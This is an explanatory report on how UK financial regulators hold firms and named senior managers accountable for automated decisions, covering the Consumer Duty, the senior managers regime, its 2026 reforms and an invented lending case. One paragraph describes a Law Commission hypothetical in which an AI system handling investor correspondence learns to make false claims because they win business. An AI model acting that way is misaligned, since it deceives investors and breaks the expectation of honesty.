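# Human Responsibility for Automated Decisions in UK Financial Services and Insurance

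## What the expectation says and what legal force it has

Banks, lenders and insurers in the United Kingdom use computer systems to make many decisions that their staff once made, such as who gets a loan, what a car insurance policy costs and when to sell a share. An automated decision is one about a person, contract or trade that a computer system produces wholly or partly, with or without artificial intelligence (AI). UK regulators expect the firm, and identifiable people inside it, to answer for the result. This expectation rests on rules about management, the treatment of customers, personal data and the control of models, rather than on a single law. Regulators wrote most of these rules for other purposes.

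Suppose a woman applies for a £6,000 loan on her bank's website. A credit-scoring model, a program that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, turns her down in a few seconds. No employee looks at the application before or afterwards. This raises three separate questions: who answers to the regulator for the refusal, whether a human took part in it, and who compensates her if the model was wrong.

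The bank answers to the regulator, and so may the senior manager in charge of lending, under a regime that makes named individuals accountable for defined areas of a firm. Whether a human took part in the decision matters under data protection law. Nobody did here, so Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation give the applicant safeguards that she would not have if an employee had meaningfully considered her case. To seek compensation, she must first complain to the bank. If its reply does not satisfy her, she can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that can award redress. She may well receive nothing, because a bank can lawfully decline to lend.

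Each of these answers can change without changing the others. If the bank hires someone to review refusals, its position under data protection law may change, but it remains just as accountable to the financial regulator. The ombudsman can make the bank pay without proof that a manager was at fault. A regulator can fine a bank for weak controls before any customer has lost money. Having a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can approve or override what a system does, does not settle who is accountable, although people often speak as though it did.

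### Why the system itself never answers

Companies have legal personality, which means they can own property, make contracts and be sued, but AI systems do not. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human being or a company behind it.

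That search can fail, leaving a harm for which no person or company is liable. The Commission calls this a "liability gap", and one of its examples comes from finance. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain agreements. Suppose a company hands all its correspondence with investors to an AI system. The system learns to make false claims about the company's products because they win more business, and nobody reads the messages before they go out. The company did not know about the false statements, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness by showing that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. That is hard if the risk had looked remote, so there may be no offence even though investors signed agreements because of false statements.

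Civil claims face different problems. A bank may buy its scoring model from a vendor that adapted another developer's model using data prepared by yet another company. The Law Commission finds it unclear which of these companies would owe the customer a duty of care. The firm using a system can stop using it but may have had little influence on its design, while a company further up the supply chain may have had much more. The customer may also need costly expert evidence to show why the model produced its output, and the developer may withhold the relevant details as trade secrets. The Commission also cautions that people and companies already cause some harms for which nobody is liable, so a gap in liability does not by itself prove that the law needs to change.

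Financial regulation narrows the gap because its rules apply to the authorised firm. A supervisor can hold the bank to its obligations without first working out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. But several of those obligations require reasonable care rather than a perfect result, so a bank that tested and monitored its model properly may have broken no rule when the model wrongly rejects a good borrower. A firm that answers for a decision must account for it and risks a sanction, though sometimes its account will be good enough to avoid one.

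Parliament could in principle give AI systems legal personality, as other countries' legal systems have done for temples and a river. The Commission set out the arguments without proposing the change. Legal personality could fill liability gaps, encourage developers by separating them from liability, and even give the systems themselves a reason to avoid it. But developers could use a system as a "liability shield", and a claim against a system would be worth little unless the system held funds. In lending, the shield objection looks much stronger than the arguments in favour. The bank chose the model, profits from it and can switch it off, and giving the model legal personality would give the bank a way to avoid liability.

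### The regulators and the Consumer Duty

Which regulator would look into the refused loan depends on what went wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The *AI Update*, the FCA's 2024 paper on how its existing rules apply to AI, lists the regulator's operational objectives as consumer protection, the integrity of the financial system and effective competition. The FCA also has a secondary objective of helping the UK economy compete internationally and grow. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees data protection in every industry.

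The FCA would want to know whether the bank treats its applicants properly. The PRA would care little about one refusal but much more about a model that misjudges risk across the loan book, because a fault that rejects good borrowers can also let in bad ones. The ICO would ask how the bank used the applicant's personal data and whether a person had any part in the decision. If the applicant suspects that the model marked her down for her race or sex, the Equality Act 2010 also applies, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces it.

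The FCA's broadest instrument here is the Consumer Duty, a set of rules that took effect in July 2023, and a year later for products that firms no longer sell. Its main principle requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly ordinary members of the public. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) summarises the three cross-cutting rules and four outcomes under this principle. The rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The outcomes require firms to design products that suit the people they sell them to (products and services), charge a fair price (price and value), explain things so that customers can decide sensibly (consumer understanding), and help customers when they need it (consumer support).

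The Duty suits automated decisions because it concerns results, so a lender cannot satisfy it merely by showing that the model ran as designed. Firms must monitor whether customers get good outcomes, as the FCA repeated in a July 2026 review. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm. At least once a year, a firm's board must review and approve a data-backed assessment of customer outcomes and plan a remedy for any that are poor.

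The Consumer Duty does not entitle anyone to a loan. In the *AI Update*, the FCA accepted that when firms use AI to assess risk, some customers will do better than others and some may drop out of the market. But it said that a firm whose AI embeds or amplifies bias, so that some groups fare worse, "might not be acting in good faith" unless it can justify the difference objectively. The word "might" leaves compliance officers with a judgement to make, as do many other parts of the Duty.

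### The order of legal force

Regulators' documents about AI differ in what they can make a firm do, and headlines obscure the difference. For example, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) is a collection of examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and testing schemes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it "guidance". That is fair in everyday English, but the document does not have the standing of the finalised guidance that accompanies the Consumer Duty. The table runs from the strongest kind of document to the weakest.

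| Kind of document | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Parliament | Binds everyone it covers | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, under which the FCA and PRA make rules |
| Binding rule | Firms must comply, and the regulator can sanction a breach | The Consumer Duty; the FCA's rule on governance, SYSC 4.1.1R |
| Formal guidance | Does not bind, but shows how the regulator reads its own rules | The FCA's finalised guidance on the Consumer Duty, FG22/5 |
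| Supervisory statement | Not a rule, but supervisors expect firms to follow it or explain themselves | The PRA's statement on model risk management for banks |
| Published examples of good practice | Add no requirement; firms compare themselves with them | The FCA's AI examples of October 2026 |
| Speech | None, though it shows how officials are thinking | A supervisor's address to a conference |

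The two middle rows are only loosely ordered, because formal guidance is mainly the FCA's instrument, supervisory statements are the PRA's, and neither binds in the way a rule does. Practical effect can also differ from legal force. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*, an overview by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, describes supervisory statements as having immediate practical consequences, whereas parliamentary reports apply pressure without creating binding rules. A bank that ignores a supervisory statement can expect difficult meetings with its regulator, but the regulator must still identify an obligation the bank broke before it can punish the bank.

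The most general official statement that someone must be accountable for an AI system is in the government's 2023 white paper, *AI Regulation: A Pro-innovation Approach*. The paper sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The accountability principle calls for effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, with "clear lines of accountability established across the AI life cycle". The principle has no statutory force. Browne Jacobson's *The Financial Conduct Authority's approach to AI regulation* (2024) explains that the government held back from legislating because it thought legal requirements might stifle innovation. According to TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI*, the government left existing regulators to interpret and apply the principles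 within their own remits.

In the *AI Update*, the FCA then matched the principle to a set of rules, and those rules are what bind a bank. Under Principle 3 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses, a firm must take reasonable care to run its business in an orderly and responsible way and to manage its risks properly. SYSC 4.1.1R, where the final R marks a binding rule, requires a firm to have robust governance arrangements, including "well defined, transparent and consistent lines of responsibility". The other main items are the senior managers regime and the board's yearly assessment under the Consumer Duty. For contestability and redress, the FCA pointed to its rules on handling complaints and to the ombudsman.

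Existing rules cover some parts of the expectation better than others. They cover accountability well, because regulators had long experience of firms in which nobody seemed to be in charge. On transparency, the FCA conceded that its framework does not specifically address whether AI systems are explainable, and it relied instead on general duties to deal openly with customers and give them the information they need. Even where coverage is good, the rules are binding but give very little detail. A requirement for "robust governance arrangements", for example, does not specify how often a bank must retest a scoring model or how many wrongly refused applicants are too many.

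### From a 2019 speech to the *AI Update*

Supervisors saw this difficulty early. James Proudman, the PRA executive in charge of supervising UK deposit takers, addressed it in *Managing Machines* (2019), a speech to an FCA conference. The Bank and the FCA had just surveyed more than 200 firms, and four fifths replied. In the early results, 80 per cent of respondents already used machine learning in some form. The median firm had six applications running and expected three more within a year.

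Proudman based his argument about responsibility on the fact that machines have no morals. If a manager tells an employee to do something unethical and the employee obeys, both have done wrong, and the employee might have refused or reported it. Proudman called this a "double-lock". A machine removes the second lock because it cannot blow the whistle on its own learning algorithm. The burden of correct behaviour therefore shifts up to the board and potentially down to the junior technical staff who build the system, while the judgement of middle managers in the front office matters less. On this view, boards should keep overseeing human incentives and accountabilities even when the work looks automatic.

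Proudman also identified the weak point, which is that when a system fails, it may be hard to tell whether the vendor designed it badly or the firm's managers introduced it badly. That would make it harder to attribute the failure to anyone. He asked what "reasonable steps" would mean for the humans in a firm when its machines learn and change over time, and left the answer to boards and regulators. The speech is not legally binding, but it contained the reasoning behind the present expectation and the question that lawyers are still putting to the FCA seven years later.

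The FCA and the Bank followed it with a joint discussion paper in 2022 on how existing requirements apply to AI. The FCA said respondents generally supported rules that do not single out a technology. After the white paper, the government asked the main regulators to publish their approaches by 30 April 2024, and the FCA issued the *AI Update* on 22 April, according to BCLP's *Emerging Themes in Financial Regulation*. The Bank also published its approach. Travers Smith's *The FCA and Bank of England's "strategic approach" to AI* describes both documents as high-level maps from the five principles to existing law, which a firm can use as a starting point.

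The FCA stated the expectation most plainly near the end of the *AI Update*, where it wrote that firms using AI in their business "remain responsible for ensuring compliance with our rules". In November 2026 it repeated the point for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as give answers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the FCA as saying that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

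### The refusal to write rules for AI

The FCA has consistently said that it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI", as its page about its approach puts it. It confirmed this about 18 months after the *AI Update*, according to Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*. In late 2025 it defended its reliance on existing frameworks before the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which criticised the regulators' approach in January 2026. In June an FCA blog post quoted by FOW (2026) again ruled out new regulations for AI. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, found in July that the overall framework "remains sound".

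The FCA's main argument for rules about outcomes is that AI changes faster than a regulator can consult on amendments to detailed rules, which are tied to the technology of the time they were written. The Consumer Duty, by contrast, applies to a scoring model from 2015 and to whatever replaces it. In the *AI Update* the FCA added that general rules also benefit consumers, because they cover new harms that specific rules would miss, and that many risks of AI are not unique to AI. The FCA also says openly that it believes flexibility is the best way to support growth and competitiveness, which Parliament has told it to pursue as a secondary objective.

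Critics reply that firms cannot tell what the general rules require of them. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts had called for the FCA to close gaps that could leave individual managers held responsible for AI failures. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked for "targeted clarity" on existing frameworks in its submission to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*. Firms and their lawyers are interested parties, since they want to know in advance what will keep them out of trouble. But uncertainty can also harm customers, because a cautious bank may shelve a model that would have let it lend to more people, and a careless one may interpret a vague rule in its own favour.

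So far, the FCA has responded with examples, which it published in October 2026. Latham & Watkins described them as helping firms apply the existing framework. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The examples also have limited legal force. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026) reported that when the FCA published similar examples on consumer understanding in March 2026, it said they were not intended to create new requirements but that firms should use them to assess their own approach. A manager who follows such an example has useful evidence to show a supervisor, but it may not be enough.

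The speed of change is a good reason not to write rules that specify kinds of model or methods of testing. It is a weaker reason not to explain what the present rules require of a person in charge, because that person's basic tasks (knowing what the system is for, checking its results, being able to stop it) do not change with each new model. Most of the industry's criticism is about the lack of such an explanation. The FCA could provide one through formal guidance on its existing rules, without writing new ones.

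## How the senior managers regime makes a named person responsible

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis, makes it possible to identify the person legally in charge of a lending model. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses, reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming not to know what was going on or by pointing to committee decisions. The bank HBOS had to be rescued in 2008, but by the time the Commission examined its failure, the regulator had fined only one former HBOS executive. Regulators already approved people for senior posts, but the Commission found that this gave nobody meaningful responsibility in practice.

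Parliament wrote the new regime into the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 in unusual detail. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the detail seemed necessary because confidence in the regulators' oversight was low after the crisis. The regime covered banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other firms authorised under the Act from December 2019.

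Under the first version of the law, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped this reversed burden of proof before it took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that the manager failed to do something they should have done. The change matters a good deal for automated decisions, because a manager who cannot explain why a model refused someone would have struggled to prove their own diligence.

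### From a job title to a sanction

The regime starts from a numbered list of roles, called senior management functions (SMFs), which the regulators consider important enough to control. The chief executive is SMF1, the chief risk function is SMF4 and the chief operations function, which usually includes technology, is SMF24. In larger firms, an executive who runs a business area and holds no other function is an SMF18, for "other overall responsibility".

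Before a firm puts someone in one of these roles, it must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper and then ask the regulator for approval. The regulator has three months to decide but usually takes much less. The PRA's final policy on reforming the regime, *PS12/26* (2026), reports a median decision time of 28 days for the three months to February 2026, down from 62 days a year earlier.

The application includes a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what the person is accountable for. Some entries are Prescribed Responsibilities, which the regulators require firms to give to a senior manager. One covers the firm's policies and procedures against financial crime. Banks, insurers and the larger firms of other kinds must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows how all the Statements fit together and who reports to whom. Supervisors can use the map to look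 for areas that nobody is responsible for.

Conduct rules govern how people behave once they are in post. Basic rules, such as acting with integrity, bind nearly all staff, and senior managers have further rules. Addleshaw Goddard's overview explains that a senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm controls their part of the business effectively and that it complies with regulatory requirements. A senior manager may also delegate only to an appropriate person and must then oversee that person's work. This delegation rule arguably does not apply when a manager leaves credit refusals to a model, because a model is not a person, so the manager must control the model under the general rules.

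The duty of responsibility is the part of the regime that senior managers worry about most. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* traces it to section 66A of the Act, which gives the power to the FCA, and section 66B, which gives it to the PRA. To use it, a regulator has to establish that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the senior manager was responsible, at the time, for the part of the business where it happened; and
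- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The regulator can then fine or publicly censure the manager, or suspend or limit their approval. If the firm broke no rule, the duty does not apply, however badly the manager behaved. A regulator could still apply the conduct rules, which do not depend on a breach by the firm. Under the FCA's guidance, the test for breaching those rules is "personal culpability", meaning that the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances.

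Certified staff rank below the senior managers and do jobs in which they could significantly harm the firm or its customers. The firm, not the regulator, must check each year that they are fit for the work and certify them. The duty of responsibility does not apply to certified staff, who include some of the people who approve trading algorithms.

### Who answers for an automated system

None of these roles is defined by a technology, so a firm has to work out which senior managers are responsible for a given system, and three are often candidates. The head of the business area that uses the system is responsible for how it affects customers. The SMF24 is normally responsible for the technology the system runs on. The SMF4 is responsible for the firm's overall risk controls, including how much risk the firm accepts. Banks that use internal models to set their capital also need a senior manager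 responsible for model risk, which is a separate discipline with its own rules.

Many firms will look to the SMF24 as the person responsible for AI, because it looks like a technology matter. Addleshaw Goddard expects this too, but warns other managers not to take comfort from it. An executive in charge of credit applications, insurance claims or complaints is responsible for how customers fare, which AI tools increasingly determine. The law firm thinks such an executive is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. On this reading, as AI spreads through a firm, more people may have to answer for a failure, without anyone being relieved of responsibility.

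That reading follows from the wording of the duty, which depends on whether the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred. Lending is still an activity when a model does it.

### An invented lender

A non-bank lender that earns £160 million a year from consumer credit, for example, is large enough to need both an SMF4 and an SMF24. In this example, the lender also has two SMF18s, a lending director who runs the loan business and a customer service director who handles complaints.

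In March, the technology team replaces the program that reads applicants' income from their bank statements. The new program has a fault and records weekly wages as monthly ones. The credit model therefore calculates weekly-paid applicants' income at about a quarter of the real figure and rejects most of them. The risk team tested the model in January, using data from the old program, and did not repeat the test after the change. The team's monthly report covers only the loans the lender made, and those borrowers are repaying very well. The rejected applicants never borrowed, so the report cannot show that they would have repaid.

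By August, the lender had refused 2,600 people it would otherwise have lent to. Ninety of them complained that the lender had their income wrong. The complaints team sent each one a standard letter about credit scoring and told nobody in the lending business.

| What went wrong | Whose Statement of Responsibilities covers it | What that person may say |
|---|---|---|
| The new program recorded incomes wrongly | Chief operations officer (SMF24) | The lending business accepted the program before it went live |
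| Nobody retested the model with the new data | Chief risk officer (SMF4) | Nobody told the risk team that the data had changed |
| The lender ignored the pattern in the complaints | Customer service director (SMF18) | Income data and credit models belong to other departments |
| Creditworthy people could not get loans for five months | Lending director (SMF18) | The specialists in technology and risk reported no problem |

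The FCA would start with the firm. The regulator would probably have a case under the Consumer Duty, because the harm was foreseeable and the lender was not monitoring what happened to people it refused. The complaints failure looks like a separate breach, since the FCA's rules require firms to look for recurring problems in the complaints they receive. Once the FCA had established a breach by the firm, it could consider the individuals.

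The FCA could pursue all four, because each was responsible for part of what happened and the duty of responsibility can apply to all of them at once. But it would have to prove its case against each one separately, and every excuse in the table is at least partly true. The lending director is probably the most exposed, because refusals of people with weekly wages must have risen sharply in a business that the director ran every day. Whether a reasonable director would have noticed depends on what "reasonable steps" means when a model makes the decisions.

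Responsibility also depends on when each person held the role. Suppose the lending director resigned in May and a deputy took over. The director may answer for accepting the new program, but only the deputy could have stopped the refusals in June and July. Addleshaw Goddard raises a similar difficulty, in which a senior manager approves a tool but has no responsibility for how it performs afterwards. This is more common with models, because a model can work well when it is approved and go wrong a year later when its data changes.

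Statements of Responsibilities divide a firm into business areas and functions, so the lender in this example can comply without naming the credit model in any of them. If the chief operations officer's Statement refers to "technology" and the lending director's to "credit decisions", each can argue in good faith that the other was responsible for the income data. The responsibilities map should reveal such gaps, but only if whoever draws it up knows how data moves between departments. Addleshaw Goddard advises firms to find out where each business area is using AI and to consider recording in the map who is meant to be responsible for it.

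A fine on a senior manager goes to the state, so the 2,600 applicants would have to seek compensation separately.

### Whether to have a senior manager for AI

Making a separate executive responsible for AI could stop other executives from blaming each other. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA raised this idea in their October 2022 discussion paper, DP5/22. The Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum, a group that brought regulators and firms together, had told them that firms were unsure how to divide responsibility for AI.

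According to Hogan Lovells, DP5/22 raised several possible changes. The largest was a dedicated senior management function for AI, a new post that would need the regulator's approval. A smaller change was a new Prescribed Responsibility for AI, which a firm could give to an existing executive. The paper also suggested a certification function for staff who develop or deploy AI systems, and asked whether managers needed guidance on reasonable steps. The regulators doubted that firms yet used AI widely enough to justify changing the regime.

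They received 54 responses and summarised them a year later in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). Most respondents opposed a new Prescribed Responsibility. Several said a firm might use AI in too many places for one person to answer for all of it, or that existing responsibilities already covered it. Many wanted accountability to stay with "local owners" in the business areas. Some objected that the change would single out a technology, and two feared it would overburden the SMF24, who would probably get the job. UK Finance (2023), the trade body for banks, opposed a dedicated function, arguing that firms have different structures.

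A minority of respondents thought a named person would have a real incentive to make sure somebody was overseeing AI. Two added that regulators would gain a single point of contact.

The majority view deserves somewhat less weight because banks and industry bodies sent more than two fifths of the responses, and their executives would have carried the new liability. The responses were also mixed. Most respondents said that existing governance was adequate or that firms were adapting it, but several asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for AI sits within a firm, and most wanted practical guidance on reasonable steps. These requests suggest that some firms were unsure who was responsible.

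*FS2/23* summarised the responses but announced no decision. The regulators later told the House of Commons Treasury Committee, during its inquiry into AI in financial services, that they still saw no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI, as Addleshaw Goddard reports. This fits their general policy of applying the same rules whatever technology a firm uses. The Committee did not insist on a new post, but in January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need. The FCA replied that it would work with the Bank and the PRA to share examples of good and poor practice, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

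The invented lender gives some support to the regulators. Most of what went wrong was outside the credit model. A senior manager for AI would have been responsible for testing the model, but not for handling complaints, and perhaps not for the program that misread the bank statements, which may have been ordinary software. A dedicated post would also have given the other four executives somebody new to blame. This person would have been a poor safeguard, because they could have been punished for refusals but would have had no authority over lending.

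Rejecting the idea still has a drawback, because nobody then has to see the whole chain of departments and suppliers. Addleshaw Goddard lists people whose role in a failure is unclear: software engineers outside the regulated firm, operational staff who do not fully understand the tool, and senior managers in other departments who understand it better than the one in charge. A regulator investigating the lender would have to reconstruct what each of them knew and when. Before 2008, bankers could blame a committee, and their successors may still be able to blame the chain. That excuse is harder to sustain now because each senior manager has a document setting out what they were responsible for.

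Firms can reduce the problem without waiting for a rule. Some respondents to DP5/22 favoured a central committee to approve AI systems and others preferred accountability in the business areas, and the Bank of England noted that a firm can have both. *AI governance for financial services firms*, a practical guide, similarly suggests that firms consider a single senior manager for AI if they use it heavily and have somebody with the skills, while keeping responsibility for a model's decisions with the executives whose business uses it. The lender could give one senior manager the narrow task of keeping a list of every automated system, the executive accountable for it and the data it depends on. The lending director would still answer for the loans, but keeping the list would have required somebody to ask in March which systems used the new income program's output.

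### What the 2026 reforms change

While lawyers were asking for more detail about AI, the government and regulators were trying to make the regime lighter, with a shared target of halving its burden on firms. The changes come in two phases. The regulators published the first on 22 April 2026, and most of it took effect two days later (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026). The second depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May (Simmons & Simmons, *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*, 2026). The bill was still before Parliament in early November, when Salem and Borley argued for it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (2026).

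On 22 October, before the Bill had passed, the regulators published proposals for how they would use it, with responses due by 22 January 2027. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA hopes to finalise the rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them in during the second half.

| Part of the regime | Changed in 2026 | Proposed for 2027 |
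|---|---|---|
| Approval of senior managers | When a post falls vacant unexpectedly, the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval, instead of 12 weeks to obtain it | For some roles, the firm notifies the regulator and needs no approval |
| Statements of Responsibilities | Firms have six months to send in updates | The regulators' rules, and no longer the Act, determine when a firm needs one |
| Certification | Firms can do a lighter yearly check if nothing important has changed | The formal certificate goes, but firms must still check that staff are suitable |
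| Conduct rules | The rules for senior managers also bind a temporary stand-in | For most other staff, firms report only cases that end in a final written warning or dismissal |
| Duty of responsibility | No change | No change |

The last row matters most for automated decisions. If a firm only has to notify the regulator of a manager's appointment, that manager will have the same duty as one the regulator approved. The FCA's summary of the first phase lists no changes about AI, so the lending director in the example would be accountable on the same basis before and after the reforms.

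Some of the smaller changes could still make responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the lender had moved responsibility for income data from the chief operations officer to the lending director in April. It could have waited until October to tell the FCA, after the wrong refusals had ended. An investigator would then depend on the lender's own records. ACA Global's *FCA SM&CR Reforms Go Live* (2026), a compliance firm's guide to the changes, tells firms not to let their internal records go out of date because of the longer reporting window. This is sensible advice, especially for firms that change their systems every few weeks.

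The proposal on certification goes in the opposite direction from DP5/22, which had considered extending certification to people who work on AI. About 139,000 people now do certified work. The FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, roughly 53 per cent of what they spend on complying with the regime. Most firms that responded to HM Treasury wanted the statutory scheme removed, and several said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority argued that the scheme maintains a sense of personal accountability below the top level. A data scientist's conduct and competence would still matter if their mistake caused harm, but there would be one fewer formal occasion for checking them.

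Replacing approval with notification also carries a risk. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that unsuitable people could get through. The FCA accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and relies on the duties that remain. The government also intends to let regulators require approval at particular firms. These safeguards are reasonable, but the duty of responsibility works only after something has gone wrong, whereas approval lets regulators check beforehand whether the person about to run an automated lending business understands it.

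### Firms with fewer named people, or none

The regime's requirements vary by firm. The example depended on the lender having a chief risk officer (SMF4) and a chief operations officer (SMF24). According to Hogan Lovells, the regime requires these roles only at banks, insurers and "enhanced" firms, which are the larger or more complex of the firms that the FCA alone regulates. "Core" and "limited scope" firms do not need them. ACA Global reports that in July 2026 the FCA raised the threshold at which a consumer lender becomes an enhanced firm from £100 million of yearly lending revenue to £130 million, to adjust for inflation. A lender with revenue of £115 million now falls below the threshold. It may no longer need a regulator-approved chief risk officer or chief operations officer, even if it uses the same credit model as a larger rival. Responsibility then falls on its chief executive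 and any other senior managers it has. With fewer senior managers, there is less room for them to blame one another, but also less chance that one of them is a specialist.

Payment and e-money firms are outside the regime unless they also hold a permission under the 2000 Act, for example to lend. They are authorised under separate legislation, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the Electronic Money Regulations 2011. Their managers must be of good repute and have suitable knowledge and experience, and the FCA can take action against the firm. But if a payment firm's fraud model wrongly freezes thousands of accounts, the FCA cannot use the duty of responsibility against the executive in charge of the model, though it could at a bank running the same model.

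Stock exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories are also outside the regime. Parliament passed legislation in 2023 to bring them in, but it is not fully in force, and HM Treasury said in April 2026 that it had no present plans to change that. Some of those it consulted argued that exchanges create similar risks to other regulated firms and should face the same standards. Others said the regime would make recruitment harder and put UK exchanges at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

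The regime is likely to cover appointed representatives more fully. These are businesses that sell financial products under the responsibility of an authorised firm. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Bill would let the FCA apply conduct rules to them directly and require the authorised firm to have a senior manager responsible for overseeing them.

The regime does not cover a technology company merely because a lender uses its credit model. If the faulty income program had come from an outside supplier, the FCA could ask the lender's chief operations officer why the lender bought it and how the lender checked it. The FCA could not use the regime to question the supplier's engineers, who may be the only people able to explain the fault.

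## What a senior manager must do when a system makes the decisions

A senior manager must take reasonable steps to prevent failures in their part of the business, but the law does not require them to prevent every one. When employees make the decisions, most managers know roughly what steps to take, such as hiring competent people, training them, checking samples of their work and following up complaints. The steps are less clear when a model decides 3,000 loan applications a day. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidance on the regime is generic and that regulators decided most of their enforcement cases before firms used modern AI.

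### What the regulator has to prove

The regulator must prove every element of the duty of responsibility, including the firm's breach and the manager's failure to take reasonable steps, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 put this burden on the regulator, replacing Parliament's original plan to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps.

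Suppose the lending director whose model refused 2,600 people after a new program misread weekly wages has no record of ever looking at refusals. Under the original plan, the missing record might have settled the case. Now the FCA has to show what a competent director would have done and that this one did not do it. If a competent director would have checked refusal rates every month, the FCA can still use the missing record as evidence that nobody checked them.

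The burden of proof therefore protects a manager less than it appears to, and good records matter a great deal. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms to keep a file of evidence ready for supervisors, including a list of AI systems, the approvals and committee minutes for them, the results of model tests and a log of how staff dealt with problems.

If the regulator uses the conduct rules instead, COCON 3.1 of the FCA's handbook requires it to prove personal culpability, meaning deliberate or unreasonable conduct. For a manager who meant no harm, the dispute under either route is usually about what a reasonable person would have done.

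### The factors in the FCA's penalties manual

Section 6.2 of the FCA's Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual (DEPP) explains how the FCA judges whether a manager took reasonable steps. The FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same post at the time, without using hindsight. As guidance, the manual gives a long but non-exhaustive list of factors. The table paraphrases those that matter most for automated decisions and applies them to a lending model.

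| Factor in DEPP 6.2 | What it could mean for a lending director |
|---|---|
| The manager's role, and the scale and complexity of the business | Closer monitoring at a lender that refuses thousands of people a week than at one with a few hundred customers |
| Whether the manager considered the available information carefully and drew a reasonable conclusion from it | Noticing that a report on repayments leaves out everyone the model refused |
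| What the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns and possible breaches | Acting quickly when complaints about wrongly recorded income start to arrive |
| Whether the manager delegated to a suitable person and supervised them | Giving the testing to someone with the skill and seniority to say that a model is not ready |
| Whether the manager kept up an adequate understanding and took expert advice where they needed it | Asking an independent specialist to check a supplier's claims about accuracy |
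| Whether the manager reviewed the controls on taking up the post and handed over properly on leaving | Telling a successor which data the model depends on and which faults are still open |

The FCA wrote these factors with human staff in mind, but most of them apply easily to automated systems. They also leave a lot open, such as whether a director should check refusals weekly or quarterly, and how large an unexplained rise should be before someone switches the model off.

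Older cases about computer systems give some guidance. Addleshaw Goddard concludes from them that boards and senior managers must think carefully about what a new AI tool is for, understand what it depends on, examine how staff prepared and tested it, approve it carefully and evaluate how it performs in use. The firm also recommends "guard rails", meaning limits on what a tool may do, and a fast response when problems appear. A competent manager would have done much the same for a new payments system in 2010. Wrongly refused applications are harder to notice than payment errors, however, because the applicant just goes elsewhere, whereas each payment has a right answer and somebody usually notices a mistake.

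### How much a manager has to understand

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the FCA's position that a senior manager can reasonably be expected to understand a system they knowingly deploy, and that a lack of understanding is no defence. Senior managers often object that they cannot fairly answer for a system that nobody can explain to them. Witnesses told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex and opaque AI tools, especially the risk of harm to consumers.

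The two sides disagree more if "understand" means that a manager can trace how a model reached each output. The law firm HCR Law argues that a system can be transparent enough for people to make sensible decisions about using it even if its internal workings are obscure. It leaves open whether a manager needs to know more than a tool's general premise and features, and in April 2026 it hoped the FCA's guidance would settle this.

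The lender's case suggests that a director needs fairly specific knowledge of a model's inputs. A chart of refusals by how often applicants are paid would have shown the fault in the income data within weeks. A course on neural networks would not have helped the director find it. To see why the chart was needed, the director had to understand that the model relied heavily on income, that another program supplied the income figure, and that this program had just changed. A person without technical training can learn this in an afternoon.

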